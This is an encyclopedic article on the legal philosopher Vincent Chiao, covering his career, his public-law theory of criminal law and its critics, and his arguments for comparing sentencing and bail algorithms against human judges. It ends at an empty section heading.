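# Vincent Chiao: Criminal Law Theorist and Writer on Algorithms in Criminal Justice

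## Education and academic posts

Vincent Chiao is a professor of law at the University of Toronto. He trained first as a philosopher and then as a lawyer. He writes on the philosophy of criminal law and has also published papers on the use of algorithms in criminal courts since 2018. His book, *Criminal Law in the Age of the Administrative State* (2018), treats criminal law as one public institution among others.

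Those papers contribute to a dispute that courts have already faced. Many American judges receive a computed estimate of a defendant's chance of reoffending before sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that such estimates must come with a warning, a decision the Harvard Law Review discussed in *State v. Loomis* (2017). Canada has moved more slowly. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) concluded the country's first comprehensive study of the subject only in October 2026.

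Chiao's main contribution is the status quo comparison, which tests whether an algorithm does better than the officials who make the decision now, with all their faults. Other scholars have disputed this test. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same volume as one of Chiao's essays, accepts that a modest improvement on present practice is worth having, but argues that nobody can recognise an improvement without some idea of the ideal it approaches. Chiao himself is fairly optimistic. JUST-AI, a European project on AI and fairness, titled its podcast episode with him "Be not afraid of AI in the courtroom". The episode summary reports his prediction that sturdier systems could help courts reach fairer verdicts, but leaves open how a litigant's due process rights should apply once they do.

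### From philosophy to law

Chiao received a BA in philosophy from the University of Virginia in 1998 and a PhD in philosophy from Northwestern University in 2006. Chiao's curriculum vitae lists the dissertation as *Self-Knowledge between Discovery and Decision*, with Axel Mueller and Marya Schechtman as advisors. The title points to an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind about whether people discover what they believe and intend, much as they discover facts about anyone else, or decide it. During the doctorate, Chiao spent a year at the Humboldt University in Berlin on a German exchange fellowship. In 2006 Chiao won the William James Prize for the best paper by a graduate student at that year's Eastern Division meeting of the American Philosophical Association.

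By then he was studying at Harvard Law School, where he earned his JD in 2008. He spent the summer of 2006 as a legal intern at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, helping to draft memoranda for its Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights. On graduating, he declined a fellowship that would have supported a year of research abroad and took the Reginald F. Lewis Fellowship, which gave him two years of research at Harvard Law School.

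Chiao's first papers on criminal law were "Action and Agency in the Criminal Law" (2009) and "Intention and Attempt" (2010). Their titles suggest that he stayed close to the subject of his dissertation, since criminal lawyers also need to know what counts as acting and what it is to intend something. In 2010–11 he clerked for Judge Juan R. Torruella of the United States Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which sits in Boston.

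### Toronto, and several departures from it

Chiao joined the Toronto law faculty in 2011. The Israel Institute for Advanced Studies' profile, *Vincent Chiao*, lists him as an assistant professor when he held a fellowship in Jerusalem in 2016. He was an associate professor by 2021. He also holds a cross-appointment at the university's Centre for Criminology & Sociolegal Studies.

Chiao made two research visits in these years. He was a Robina Visiting Fellow in spring 2014 and held the Jerusalem fellowship from March to June 2016. The Robina Institute of Criminal Law and Criminal Justice, at the University of Minnesota, does applied work on the penal system. Its reports include a comparison of probation revocation law in 21 states and a national survey of the authorities that decide on release from prison.

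From October 2017 to January 2018, Chiao worked as an Assistant Crown Attorney (Ontario's term for a public prosecutor) at College Park in Toronto. It is the only prosecutorial post he lists. His book and his first paper on algorithms both came out later in 2018.

His teaching has covered a wider range of subjects than his research. He has taught first-year criminal law and criminal procedure, as well as civil procedure, administrative law (the law that governs public agencies), and seminars on criminalization and the philosophy of criminal law. He also founded an externship in appellate criminal law, a course that places students in legal practice. In June 2018 he received the Mewett Teaching Award. The graduating class selects one professor for the award, according to the University of Toronto's *Faculty of Law*.

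Chiao then spent most of three years elsewhere. For 2021–22 he was the William Lyon Mackenzie King Visiting Professor of Canadian Studies at Harvard, where he taught through both the philosophy department and the law school, according to the Weatherhead Center's *Canada Program*. In fall 2022 he moved to the University of Richmond in Virginia as Tyler Haynes Professor of Interdisciplinary Studies, a chair that the law school shares with the Jepson School of Leadership Studies. This seems to have been a change of job rather than another visit, since his curriculum vitae lists Richmond under employment and Harvard under visiting positions. In an interview that November, Richmond Law's *Get to Know Professor Vincent Chiao* (2022), he mentioned the Toronto weather and said that after more than ten years at Toronto he "was looking to make a change" and that the pairing of law with leadership studies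 appealed to him.

In the same interview, Chiao called his path "a pretty conventional academic career" and attributed part of it to luck. He credited a strong faculty at the start and a group of young academics at other law schools who shared his interests and were still meeting ten years later. He advised students to worry less about choosing the right courses for a career and to take a few classes on subjects they know little about.

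The Richmond appointment lasted one academic year. Chiao was a visiting professor at New York University School of Law in fall 2023 and has since returned to Toronto. Richmond Law's profile, *Vincent Chiao*, is out of date and still lists the Haynes chair as his current post. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law's profile, *Vincent Chiao*, gives his present title as Professor and Associate Dean, Graduate Programs. The faculty is now named after Henry N. R. Jackman, and its graduate programmes range from a weekend master's degree for working people to a research doctorate. The doctorate admits five students a year from more than 80 applicants, according to the faculty's *An unparalleled learning experience*.

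From 2021 to 2024, Chiao held a federal research grant of $64,584 with François Tanguay-Renaud and Boris Babic. During those years he published on statistical evidence, explanation and the rule of law. His research summary in *Vincent Chiao* says his current themes include how law fits into official and informal social orders, punishment's part in the evolution of cooperation, and the idea that the rule of law is "a social technology". His drafts in progress include one on excess incarceration and another on how retributive feelings relate to cooperation.

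### What criminal law theory asks

Through criminal law, state officials deliberately make some citizens worse off and publicly condemn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* sets out the questions this raises: what functions criminal law serves, what justifies keeping it, which conduct it may reach, when a person is responsible for that conduct, and what rules of evidence and procedure should govern the attempt to prove responsibility. Chiao's book is mostly about function and justification, while his papers on algorithms deal more with procedure and evidence.

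Retributivism, the best-known position on punishment, holds that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it. For consequentialists, a prison term must do some good, for instance by deterring others or by keeping a dangerous person where he cannot offend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* also describes mixed theories, which draw on both ideas, and abolitionists, who would replace punishment rather than justify it. A mixed theorist might say that preventing crime is the reason to have prisons, and that desert limits how long a person may be held there.

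Proportionality is the principle that the severity of a sentence should fit the seriousness of the offence. It follows naturally from retributivism, since someone who deserves punishment presumably deserves a certain amount of it, but many people who are not retributivists also accept it as a limit. The principle is more useful for ranking sentences than for setting their length. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery calls for a longer sentence than shoplifting, but it is much harder to say whether the robber should get three years or six. Two judges who both believe in proportionality can disagree about that without either making an obvious mistake.

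### Where officials have discretion

Discretion is the freedom the law leaves officials to choose among lawful options, and they use it throughout a criminal case. A police officer who finds drugs on someone may arrest the person or let them go with a warning. A prosecutor decides whether to pursue the case, on which charge, and what to offer in return for a guilty plea. At bail, a judge decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. After a conviction, a judge picks a sentence, often from a wide range. These choices affect one another. A heavier charge raises the sentencing range, and an accused person in jail has a strong reason to plead guilty quickly.

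Complaints about this are much older than the algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Punishment* (2018) describes an earlier American version of the argument, about indeterminate prison sentences. Penal officials had wide say over how long a prisoner served, because release was supposed to depend on rehabilitation. Critics thought this was unfair. Reformers turned to sentences of fixed length, and then adopted the doctrine of "just deserts" as the standard for setting that length.

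*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), by researchers at Duke University and Sungkyunkwan University, tested whether simple formulas could reproduce judges' decisions from court data. The formulas mostly could, but in some cases judges differed substantially from one another despite fixed standards, so similar defendants fared differently. This suggests that human judges, in the kind of comparison Chiao proposes, already decide fairly mechanically, with the added drawback that a defendant's treatment can depend on which judge hears the case.

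### What a risk assessment tool does

A risk assessment tool is a statistical instrument that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court. Its developers start with records of past defendants whose later conduct they know. They look for facts that went together with the outcome and give each one a weight. In the simplest design the score for a new defendant is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

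Each x is a fact about the person, such as age or the number of earlier arrests, and each w is the weight for that fact. Cut-off points then sort the scores into bands such as low, medium and high risk. Suppose police rearrested 30 of every 100 past defendants in one band. The next defendant in that band gets an estimate of 30 percent, but the score does not show whether this defendant is more like the 30 who were rearrested or the 70 who were not.

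The outcome being predicted depends on the stage of the case. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), a survey study, told its respondents that at bail the prediction concerns whether the defendant will appear for later hearings and helps the judge set the bail amount, while at sentencing it concerns future crime and helps the judge decide on time in prison. The inputs also differ, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) shows by listing those for separate scales in COMPAS, a tool widely used in American courts. The scale for pretrial misconduct uses pending charges and earlier failures to comply before trial, but also employment, stable housing and ties to the community. The inputs for violent reoffending include any history of violence, problems at school or work, and age at first arrest.

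Several of these describe a person's circumstances more than any wrongdoing, and arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. A formula that doesn't use race can therefore still carry over racial bias from the system that produced its data, a point the *Primer* also makes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the choices of what outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy are value judgments. That seems right, because a tool that counts any rearrest as failure will rank people differently from one that counts only violent crime, and data can't settle which of the two a court should care about.

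The risk score normally goes to a judge, who may ignore it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes research on Virginia, where judges at first changed their sentencing in response to risk scores but later relied on them less. If judges had followed the scores strictly, young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to everyone else. Being young raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending, but many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency because they think a 19-year-old is less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who did the same thing.

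The case of the young defendant shows that predicted risk and desert can conflict. According to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), utilitarians (the most familiar kind of consequentialist) will generally tolerate more false positives, meaning people wrongly marked as dangerous, for the sake of public safety. Retributivists object that a person should lose his liberty for something he has done, not for being "at risk" of doing something. Some places have already written prediction into law; Pennsylvania, for example, requires judges to consider future dangerousness at sentencing.

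Chiao's first proposal for algorithmic sentencing, *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), largely avoids this objection because its algorithm would estimate what sentence a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as proportionate, whereas a risk assessment tool estimates what the defendant will do.

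## Criminal law judged as a public institution

Chiao spent nearly a decade on older questions in criminal law theory before writing about algorithms. The first two papers Chiao lists, from 2009 and 2010, are about the elements of guilt. Courts ordinarily convict only people who have acted, so a thought alone is not a crime, and they ordinarily convict someone of an attempt only if that person meant to commit the crime. A philosopher can study both requirements without saying much about the state.

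The later papers turn to institutions. The title of "Ex Ante Fairness in Criminal Law and Procedure" (2012) refers to fairness judged before anyone knows who will be accused or victimized. "Discretion and Domination in Criminal Procedure" (2015) takes up the work of Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. On Pettit's view, a prosecutor's power to ruin a defendant on a whim is a problem even if the prosecutor is kind. "Mass Incarceration and the Theory of Punishment" (2017), whose title Chiao reused for a chapter of his book, argues that a theory of punishment that ignores costs and benefits gives no grounds for objecting to the sheer number of people a state imprisons.

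### The picture the book rejects

Liberal political theorists have long judged states by whether they treat their citizens as equals and give them the means to live well. In *Criminal Law in the Age of the Administrative State* (2018), Chiao sees no reason to judge criminal law differently. He opposes a familiar account on which people have certain rights before any state exists, and criminal law condemns and punishes those who violate them. On that account, the state acts much as a neighbour does who blames someone for behaving badly, though the state can also imprison people. Chiao finds this an astonishing way to think about coercive power.

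The first chapter, *Criminal Law as Public Law I*, supports this with history. Over the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, public institutions took control of most of the criminal process. Chiao compares the change to the growth of the welfare state in the early twentieth century. In his account, crime had been mainly the victim's private misfortune and became a burden that the public shares.

History can't settle what criminal law ought to do. Even if the state simply took over an old moral task, as a retributivist may say, it now pays for policing, courts and prisons with public money, so someone has to justify spending that money on retribution when schools and hospitals also need it. Chiao doesn't rule out a good justification, but he insists that retributivists must argue for it on political grounds, because facts about how private people may blame one another can't provide it.

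### Cooperation, and what makes it worth having

Chiao's alternative, the public law conception, begins with the shared rules that allow strangers to live together. Most people will follow such rules if they expect others to do the same. The difficulty is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 100 people can each pay 10 into a fund, and every 10 paid in produces benefits worth 20, which all 100 share equally. If everyone pays, each person gets back 20. But someone who doesn't pay keeps 10 and loses only 0.20 in benefits, so they are 9.80 better off whatever the others do. If all 100 reason this way, the fund produces no benefits.

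A penalty changes the calculation once its size, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds 9.80. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 98. People who would have paid anyway also benefit, since they can now cooperate without expecting others to exploit them. *Criminal Law as Public Law II*, the book's second chapter, describes criminal law as a form of such "negative reciprocity" and calls stabilising cooperation with public institutions its basic function. Criminal law may have other functions, but it must perform this one adequately.

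If criminal law exists to support other institutions, its value depends on theirs. Police who enforced apartheid stabilised a social order, but that did not count in their favour. Chiao therefore sets two conditions. The institutions behind the rules must deserve support, and punishing people in a given case must fit the principles that justify supporting those institutions. Jailing the parents of truants may fail the second condition even in a country with excellent schools, because it may conflict with the reasons for having schools.

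Neither condition settles which institutions deserve support. *Criminal law* (2018), an article from a *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* symposium on the book, points out that a libertarian, a utilitarian or a welfarist could each supply an answer. Chiao's answer is "anti-deference", a democratic egalitarian ideal adapted from Pettit, which holds that people should be able to live without having to show deference to others. For that they need an equal say in making the law and effective access to what Chiao calls central capabilities, meaning whatever a person must be able to do or be to live without shame. Bodily integrity and adequate health care are plausible examples.

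Chiao describes the ideal as loosely consequentialist and "egalitarian but not equalizing". It requires that each person can live as a peer among peers, but not that incomes be equal, and it gives offenders' interests the same weight as everyone else's. A reader can reject this ideal and still accept the two conditions of the public law conception, so that conception is harder to refute than the egalitarian theory Chiao attaches to it.

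### Tax evasion under both views

If a restaurant owner hides $50,000 of income from the tax office, a retributivist first has to find the wrong that deserves punishment. Nobody has a natural duty to hand over a fifth of a restaurant's profits; the owner owes that amount only because a legislature set it. The retributivist can deny that tax evasion belongs in the criminal law, a position few people would accept, or say that evasion is wrong because the owner breaks a fair rule and takes advantage of those who follow it.

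In the chapter *Reasons to Criminalize*, Chiao argues that the popular "wrongfulness principle", which limits criminal law to morally wrongful conduct, is either empty or implausible. If breaking a reasonable rule, as tax evaders do, is enough to make conduct wrong, the principle rules out very little that a sensible legislature would want to prohibit. If it isn't enough, states have to give up criminal enforcement of taxes, fishing quotas and much other regulation. A retributivist can fairly answer that the principle still rules out pointless and unfair offences. But applying it requires deciding which rules are fair, which is a judgment about public institutions.

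Chiao would start with the tax system. If it pays for things that help people live as equals, and taxpayers had an equal say in designing it, the first condition holds. Honest restaurant owners will not keep paying for long if rivals who evade tax go unpunished, so there is also a case for some sanction. Whether the sanction should be a prison term depends on the alternatives. More audits or a civil penalty might secure the same payments with less damage to the owner, the staff and public finances. If prosecutors charged small restaurants while large companies negotiated settlements, the prosecutions could fail the second condition even if every owner they charged was guilty.

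Both approaches can lead to the same conviction, but the retributivist bases it on the owner's conduct, while Chiao's judgment also depends on what the tax is for and what else would make people pay it.

### Too many crimes and too many prisoners

Chiao regards tax evasion as closer to the normal case of crime than murder. In modern states, most offences are *mala prohibita*, acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them. He argues that this is a problem for theories that posit a moral core, including Joel Feinberg's influential account of criminal law as a system of direct prohibitions. According to *The End of the Criminal Law?* (2020), Miller's review of the book, Chiao also argues that people disagree more than theorists admit about which acts are plainly wrong, and that many serious crimes depend on earlier legal rules, as theft depends on property law.

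So immorality is neither enough to justify making something a crime nor always necessary. A proposed offence has to be better than other responses, such as a public health programme. This test is demanding in principle, but in practice it may restrain a legislature less than the wrongfulness principle would. Politicians who want a new offence can usually predict good effects from it, and such predictions are hard to disprove in advance.

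Chiao treats procedure the same way. Defendants generally have more protection in criminal cases than in civil ones, but people can also be locked up through civil commitment. He would match the safeguards to what the person stands to lose, whether the hearing is called criminal or civil.

Chiao's argument about mass incarceration concerns its scale. Suppose the police in one city catch 50 burglars a year, and the police in a similar city with a larger budget catch 500. If every burglar deserves two years in prison, a strict retributivist has no complaint about either city, because if each sentence is deserved, so is the total. Yet modern retributivism developed partly as a protest against the state power that utilitarian theories seemed to allow. Ewing (2022), in *Mass Incarceration as Distributive Injustice*, also finds that the traditional justifications of punishment do not explain well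 what is distinctively unjust about mass incarceration, and turns to questions of distribution.

Retributivists can reply that many American sentences are longer than offenders deserve. This is a good reply, but Chiao argues in *How much is too much?*, a later blog post about his research, that it doesn't go far enough. Sentences of quite different lengths may all count as proportionate, and most crimes go unpunished, so the United States could imprison many more people without punishing anyone innocent or punishing anyone disproportionately. A third of robberies and half of aggravated assaults there go unreported. One advocacy group estimates that there are 433,000 sexual assaults a year and that 975 of every 1,000 perpetrators go free. That comes to about 422,000 unpunished assaults a year, close to the number of people who entered prison in 2021. The estimate is rough, but the argument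 depends only on unpunished serious crime being common.

Chiao objects to mass incarceration because the state had better options. He describes the choice as "schools now" or "prisons later". Where spending on schools would prevent crimes that later lead to imprisonment, it would also improve the lives of people the state would otherwise lock up, and their interests count as much as anyone's.

### Responsibility

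Some of Chiao's critics think that this leaves out respect for the offender. Antony Duff, the philosopher whom Miller calls Chiao's main foil, set out the worry in his symposium paper, *Responsibility and Criminal Law* (2018). The critic he describes argues that people who treat one another as responsible agents respond to wrongdoing with blame, and that conviction and punishment are the formal version of that response. On this view, a state that renounced retribution would no longer be treating its citizens as responsible.

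The book's last chapter, *Responsibility without Resentment*, answers this objection. A state can hold to account only the offenders it catches, and how many it catches depends on what it spends on police and courts. The idea of responsibility can't determine how large that budget should be or how to divide it between punishing past crimes and preventing future ones. Chiao also denies that guilt lowers a person's standing with public institutions. An attacker may be liable to be harmed by a victim who fights back, but that doesn't allow officials to give the attacker's interests less weight than an innocent person's.

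This seems right about the size of the system but is less convincing about what should happen in the courtroom. Someone can agree that politics decides how many burglars come to trial and still think that the court owes each of them a judgment on what they did. Scholars were debating the link between punishment and responsibility when the book came out. Galoob (2020), in *Criminal Law and/as Political Theory*, reviewed the book together with Erin Kelly's *The Limits of Blame: Rethinking Punishment and Responsibility*.

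### Morality, authority and the reviewers

Chiao's "Reply to Critics" dates from 2018, before the reviews by Miller, Galoob and Peter Ramsay, so any answer to them has to come from the book's arguments.

The mildest objection came from the symposium. *Criminal law* sets anti-deference aside, questions whether political and moral justifications have to compete, and proposes that they complement each other. Chiao could accept much of this, since the restaurant owner may both damage a fair tax system and do something wrong. But Chiao could not let the moral judgment block a criminal law that the political argument supports, because that would bring back the wrongfulness principle.

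Miller thinks Chiao's criticism of moralistic theories of criminal law is misdirected. Courts find people guilty or innocent, and the law uses concepts of fault, excuse and justification. If the theories are inconsistent, Miller argues, it is because the law they try to make sense of is itself moralistic and inconsistent. Miller also complains that the book contains almost no criminal law. It discusses seven cases, all American and mostly about procedure, and its central case is a constitutional claim against a county social services department.

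Miller's more original point is that a conviction produces a moral verdict, whereas theorists usually worry about whether morality goes into the criminal law. A conviction marks a person as a "criminal" whether the offence was homicide or tearing the tag off a pillow. The public can then believe that millions of people, disproportionately poor and Black or brown, deserved what happened to them. Miller concludes that a system without this moral claim might be welcome, but it would be administrative law with heavier sanctions rather than criminal law.

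Chiao has a partial answer. He is asking what would justify the institution, and an institution's official description may not justify it. His standard can also account for the harm Miller describes, since central capabilities are what people need to live without shame, and a criminal record is a public source of shame. The book is less clear about how much condemnation a system of sanctions can lose before people stop taking its rules seriously.

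Ramsay (2022), in *Review of Vincent Chiao*, finds much of the case against retributivism compelling but objects that Chiao's theory is not political enough, because Chiao asks how the state should distribute advantages without asking what a state is or where its authority comes from. For Ramsay, a state is an association of people who consent to its rule, and it has authority because it represents them as agents with rights over their own lives. Someone who knowingly attacks another person denies in practice that such rights exist, and the state punishes the attacker to uphold them. This would explain why courts still require proof of what the accused intended or knew in crimes of violence but not for most regulatory offences, a difference that has no special place in Chiao's theory.

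Ramsay also sees a danger to liberty. If freedom of movement is one capability among many, officials may trade it for gains in health or self-esteem. Chiao rejects the US Supreme Court's decision in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), which held that social workers did not violate a child's constitutional right to liberty when they failed to protect him from a father they knew might harm him. Ramsay expects that a state with a duty to prevent such harm would soon acquire a duty to find out about it, and would start watching everyone's private relationships.

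Ramsay prefers the legal philosopher Alan Brudner's theory of punishment, which Chiao rejects in the book as another strict theory that would justify punishment whether or not it achieves anything socially desirable. Chiao accepts that impunity can damage cooperation, and that public condemnation may therefore have some use. Ramsay admits that there are plenty of reasons to doubt that punishing people on Brudner's grounds is just.

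The point about liberty is harder to answer. Chiao could reply that a state that spied on every household would hardly free its citizens from deference. But in a loosely consequentialist theory, a large enough benefit could outweigh even that serious harm.

### How much punishment is too much

Anyone who calls a prison system excessive needs some idea of what would be enough. Chiao has returned to this problem several times since the book. The full title of *What Does It Mean to End Mass Incarceration* (2023), his review essay on Katherine Beckett's *Ending Mass Incarceration*, also includes the question of how we would know if we had done it. The essay cites *The Inherent Problem with Mass Incarceration*, in which Donelson (2022) argues that critics focus on racial disparities, bad conditions and rising costs, and neglect what is wrong with mass incarceration as such.

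In February 2024 Chiao gave a talk at the University of Alabama called "Incarceration's Goldilocks Problem". He argued that a prison system can be unjustly large even if it violates nobody's rights, according to Doherty (2024), in *Vincent Chiao presents recent research in Washington and Alabama*. An article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, which seems to have grown out of the talk, distinguishes three ways of defining excess. Chiao summarised them in the blog post:

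- A system is excessive if the state could release some prisoners without any increase in crime. Some people would gain and nobody would lose.
- A system is excessive if the state could replace some imprisonment with less harmful measures and keep crime at the same level.
- A system is excessive if the harm to prisoners outweighs the harm that their imprisonment spares potential victims.

The first two definitions avoid trading prisoners' interests against victims', but they allow no increase in crime. If releasing 1,000 people would lead to one more bicycle theft, and nothing else would prevent that theft, their imprisonment would not be excessive under either definition. It would be under the third, but that definition requires someone to put a value on safety, and people who fear crime may find it condescending to hear that their safety doesn't justify the imprisonment.

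Chiao responds by taking the values from people's own behaviour. Most people accept some risk for convenience when they choose a route home or decide whether to buy an alarm, and jury awards and surveys provide further evidence of how they value safety. He adds that researchers would have to correct such data for morally important biases. That correction could be very large. A person who walks home through a dangerous area may be unable to afford a taxi, and an egalitarian can hardly conclude from the choice that the person places a low value on safety.

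Reformers also have to deal with people's wish to punish. In January 2024 Chiao spoke at a *Washington University Law Review* symposium on criminal justice minimalism, the view that a state should keep criminal law but use much less of it. Langer (2024) sets minimalism against the background of three positions that have dominated American debate in recent decades: toughness on crime, penal abolitionism and civil libertarianism. According to Doherty, Chiao's paper, "Minimalism and the Retributive Sentiments", discussed the evolved human disposition to resent, blame and punish people who break social norms, and how it bears on efforts to moderate punishment in the United States.

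In Chiao's public law conception, the case for criminal law rests on people's willingness to cooperate when they trust that cheats will be punished. If that trust depends on satisfying resentment, a state that sharply cut its prison population could weaken the cooperation that criminal law is supposed to protect. The case for "schools now" is much stronger if people would be satisfied with milder sanctions, or with less crime.

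## The case for algorithms in bail and sentencing, from 2018

By 2018 Chiao had criticised the unchecked power of officials over defendants and argued that people should judge criminal law by what it achieves, as they would any public institution. These views may have led him to ask whether a formula could do better than a judge's discretion, though this is an inference from the order and content of his work. *Predicting Proportionality* starts from the narrower complaint that leaving proportionality to each judge invites arbitrariness and bias.

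### Predicting the judges

Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the proposal would work. Someone first collects many past cases and the sentences judges gave. A judge with a new case enters the facts that matter to sentencing, and the algorithm predicts the sentence that judges in that jurisdiction would consider appropriate. Chiao calls the result "a particularized snapshot of the central tendency" in similar cases. The judge may depart from it but has to give reasons either way, so that sentencing doesn't become rubber-stamping. The new sentence is then added to the data.

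Ryberg cites a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases. Suppose judges in one province sentence similar burglars to between 6 and 30 months, with an average of 18. A judge inclined to give 30 months may not know that this is unusual. If the prediction leads such judges to reconsider, sentences might run from 12 to 24 months while the average stays at 18.

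Defenders of judicial discretion worry about justice in the individual case. Chiao's main safeguard is that the prediction is only advisory. He expects judges to watch for what psychologists call "broken leg" cases, in which a rare event makes an otherwise reliable forecast wrong. For example, a man who goes to the cinema every Friday won't go this Friday if he has just broken his leg. Advisory predictions also limit the power of prosecutors, who under a rigid scheme can restrict a judge's options through their choice of charge.

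Moral particularists deny that general principles settle how much a fact counts, since the same fact may make one act worse and another better. They would object to some other scholars' proposals to program fixed weights for aggravating and mitigating factors. Chiao's algorithm learns from judges' decisions on whole cases. It needs some pattern that links facts to sentences, but nobody has to treat that pattern as a moral rule. Chiao thinks it would be surprising, and rather disturbing, if no such pattern existed.

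Judges also disagree about what punishment is for. Canada's Criminal Code lists several purposes and the Supreme Court has added retribution, so two judges can follow the law while pursuing different purposes. Chiao replies that nearly all major theories of punishment accept proportionality, so a court can use the prediction without first choosing a theory.

He returned to the principle in "Proportionality and Its Discontents" (2022). Since 2018 he has also argued, in writing about mass incarceration, that sentences of quite different lengths can all count as proportionate. On that view, the 2018 algorithm could make sentences more consistent, but there would be no special reason to treat the average as the right sentence.

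### When the average is wrong

Ryberg's objection starts from that gap. Suppose the burglars deserve 6 months. Without the algorithm, a few of them get 6 months. With it, none do, because sentences start at 12. Those who would have received 30 months are better off, but those who would have received 6 are worse off, so a retributivist has no clear reason to prefer the algorithm. Many retributivists do think current sentences are too long. Andreas von Hirsch, a leading theorist of proportionality, holds that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes.

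One could answer that equal treatment matters in itself. Ryberg replies that nobody has worked out how to weigh equality between offenders against how far each sentence is from the deserved one. Public confidence in the courts doesn't settle the matter either, since people may not notice disparity that follows no obvious pattern.

He concludes that the proposal faces a dilemma. Training an algorithm on actual sentences is workable, but the algorithm would inherit their faults. Training it on ideal sentences would require judges to work out the right answer in a great many cases, and its advice would then conflict with the sentencing law the legislature has passed. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends automated sentencing in principle but shares the concern about training on actual sentences. Where courts overpunish, Thomsen calls training on past cases "practically pointless"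 and would have people program a theory of just sentencing directly.

This problem is especially serious for Chiao because he thinks the United States imprisons far too many people. An algorithm trained on American sentences could help keep them at their current level. His best reply is probably that a defendant suffers a separate wrong when his sentence depends on which judge hears the case, and that legislatures can reduce sentences across the board while keeping them consistent.

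The predictions might also get worse with use. In *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, Poama relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if people judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority of them is more reliable than one alone. Three such judges who are each right 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question reach a correct majority 64.8 percent of the time. A judge who knows this has good reason to copy the prediction. But once many judges copy it, new sentences reflect little independent judgment, and the algorithm increasingly learns from its own output. Courts could reduce the problem by having judges record a provisional sentence before they see the prediction. Earlier Canadian efforts to give judges sentencing data, by contrast, failed because the judges weren't interested.

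### What each stage adds

In a 2019 article, Chiao extended the argument to the rest of the criminal process. Bail law already requires officials to predict whether an accused person will come to court or commit another offence. Courts therefore have to choose between statistics and intuition, and Chiao's status quo comparison tests which predicts better.

Biased data affect both. Surveys find similar rates of illegal drug use among Black and white people, but Black users are more likely to come into contact with the criminal justice system. A tool that counts earlier arrests will carry this disparity into bail decisions, and so will a judge who reads the same arrest record. Chiao therefore proposes to measure introduced racial skew, the disparity that one stage adds to the disparity already present in its cases:

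introduced skew = group's share of those detained − group's share of those arrested

In an invented city, 500 of 1,000 arrestees belong to group A. Judges detain 300 people, 180 of them from A. The group makes up 50 percent of arrestees but 60 percent of detainees, so the judges add 10 percentage points of skew. Using a tool to choose the 300 detainees results in 150 from A, which adds no skew. If the police arrested members of A too readily, that bias remains with either method.

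Chiao would compare both accuracy and skew. If the tool does better on one measure and no worse on the other, the choice is easy. If it is more accurate but adds skew, the political community has to decide how much added skew to accept for the gain in accuracy.

His main evidence was a study by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, who trained a machine-learning algorithm on New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have returned to court, so the researchers compared stricter and more lenient judges who received similar cases. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut what they called crime, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent with no rise in crime. It still outperformed the judges when the researchers required the racial mix of detainees to match that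 of arrestees.

Chiao cautioned that the result counted in favour of algorithms only if it proved robust. In the simulation, the algorithm decided alone, whereas real judges, like those in Virginia, may come to rely on a score less. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who had co-written the study, later drew lessons from a justice system that already used algorithms widely in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021). Its title suggests that they saw weaknesses in both the algorithms and the human decision-makers.

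Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and proposes studying each tool in the organisation that uses it. Chiao's test can accommodate this only if researchers go beyond comparing the tool's predictions with the judges' decisions and compare a court that has the tool with a court that doesn't.

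### The claim that every case is unique

Many lawyers object that a formula is too crude for decisions about individuals. A mandatory minimum sentence is already a very simple algorithm, and it is often too crude. But Chiao points out that we can conclude little from this about a model with hundreds or thousands of inputs, just as we wouldn't conclude from a four-by-four grid of pixels that no digital image could represent the *Mona Lisa*.

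On the strongest reading Chiao considers, the objection is that courts need not treat like cases alike, which would condemn most existing law as well as the algorithms. A milder version is that several outcomes may be equally justifiable. Chiao accepts this but argues that a tool can recommend a range of outcomes and still rule out mistakes. For example, judges may treat unemployment as a sign of future offending when the evidence shows that it matters little.

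A second reading is that no two cases are alike in every relevant respect. This hardly matters for bail, because the legal test is whether a person's risk is unreasonable, and two people can pose the same risk for different reasons.

Algorithms might still miss things a judge would notice. Chiao takes this seriously as an empirical claim, but insists on comparing algorithms with judges as they actually work, often in a hurry and with little information. Studies have found that the time of day, the race of the accused and an upcoming election can affect judges' decisions. Chiao expects algorithms to help most in routine cases, which now get little attention.

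He adds that if no two defendants are comparable, nobody can show that a court treated a Black defendant worse than a similar white one. Racial disparity in American federal sentencing rose after the sentencing guidelines stopped being binding, though other changes may explain this correlation.

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) argues that the right to be "treated as an individual" entitles people to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, a reading that Chiao's three do not cover. Giving a model more inputs would not necessarily satisfy that right, because a very detailed model could still place most of the burden of wrongful suspicion on one neighbourhood.

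### Who should check the tool

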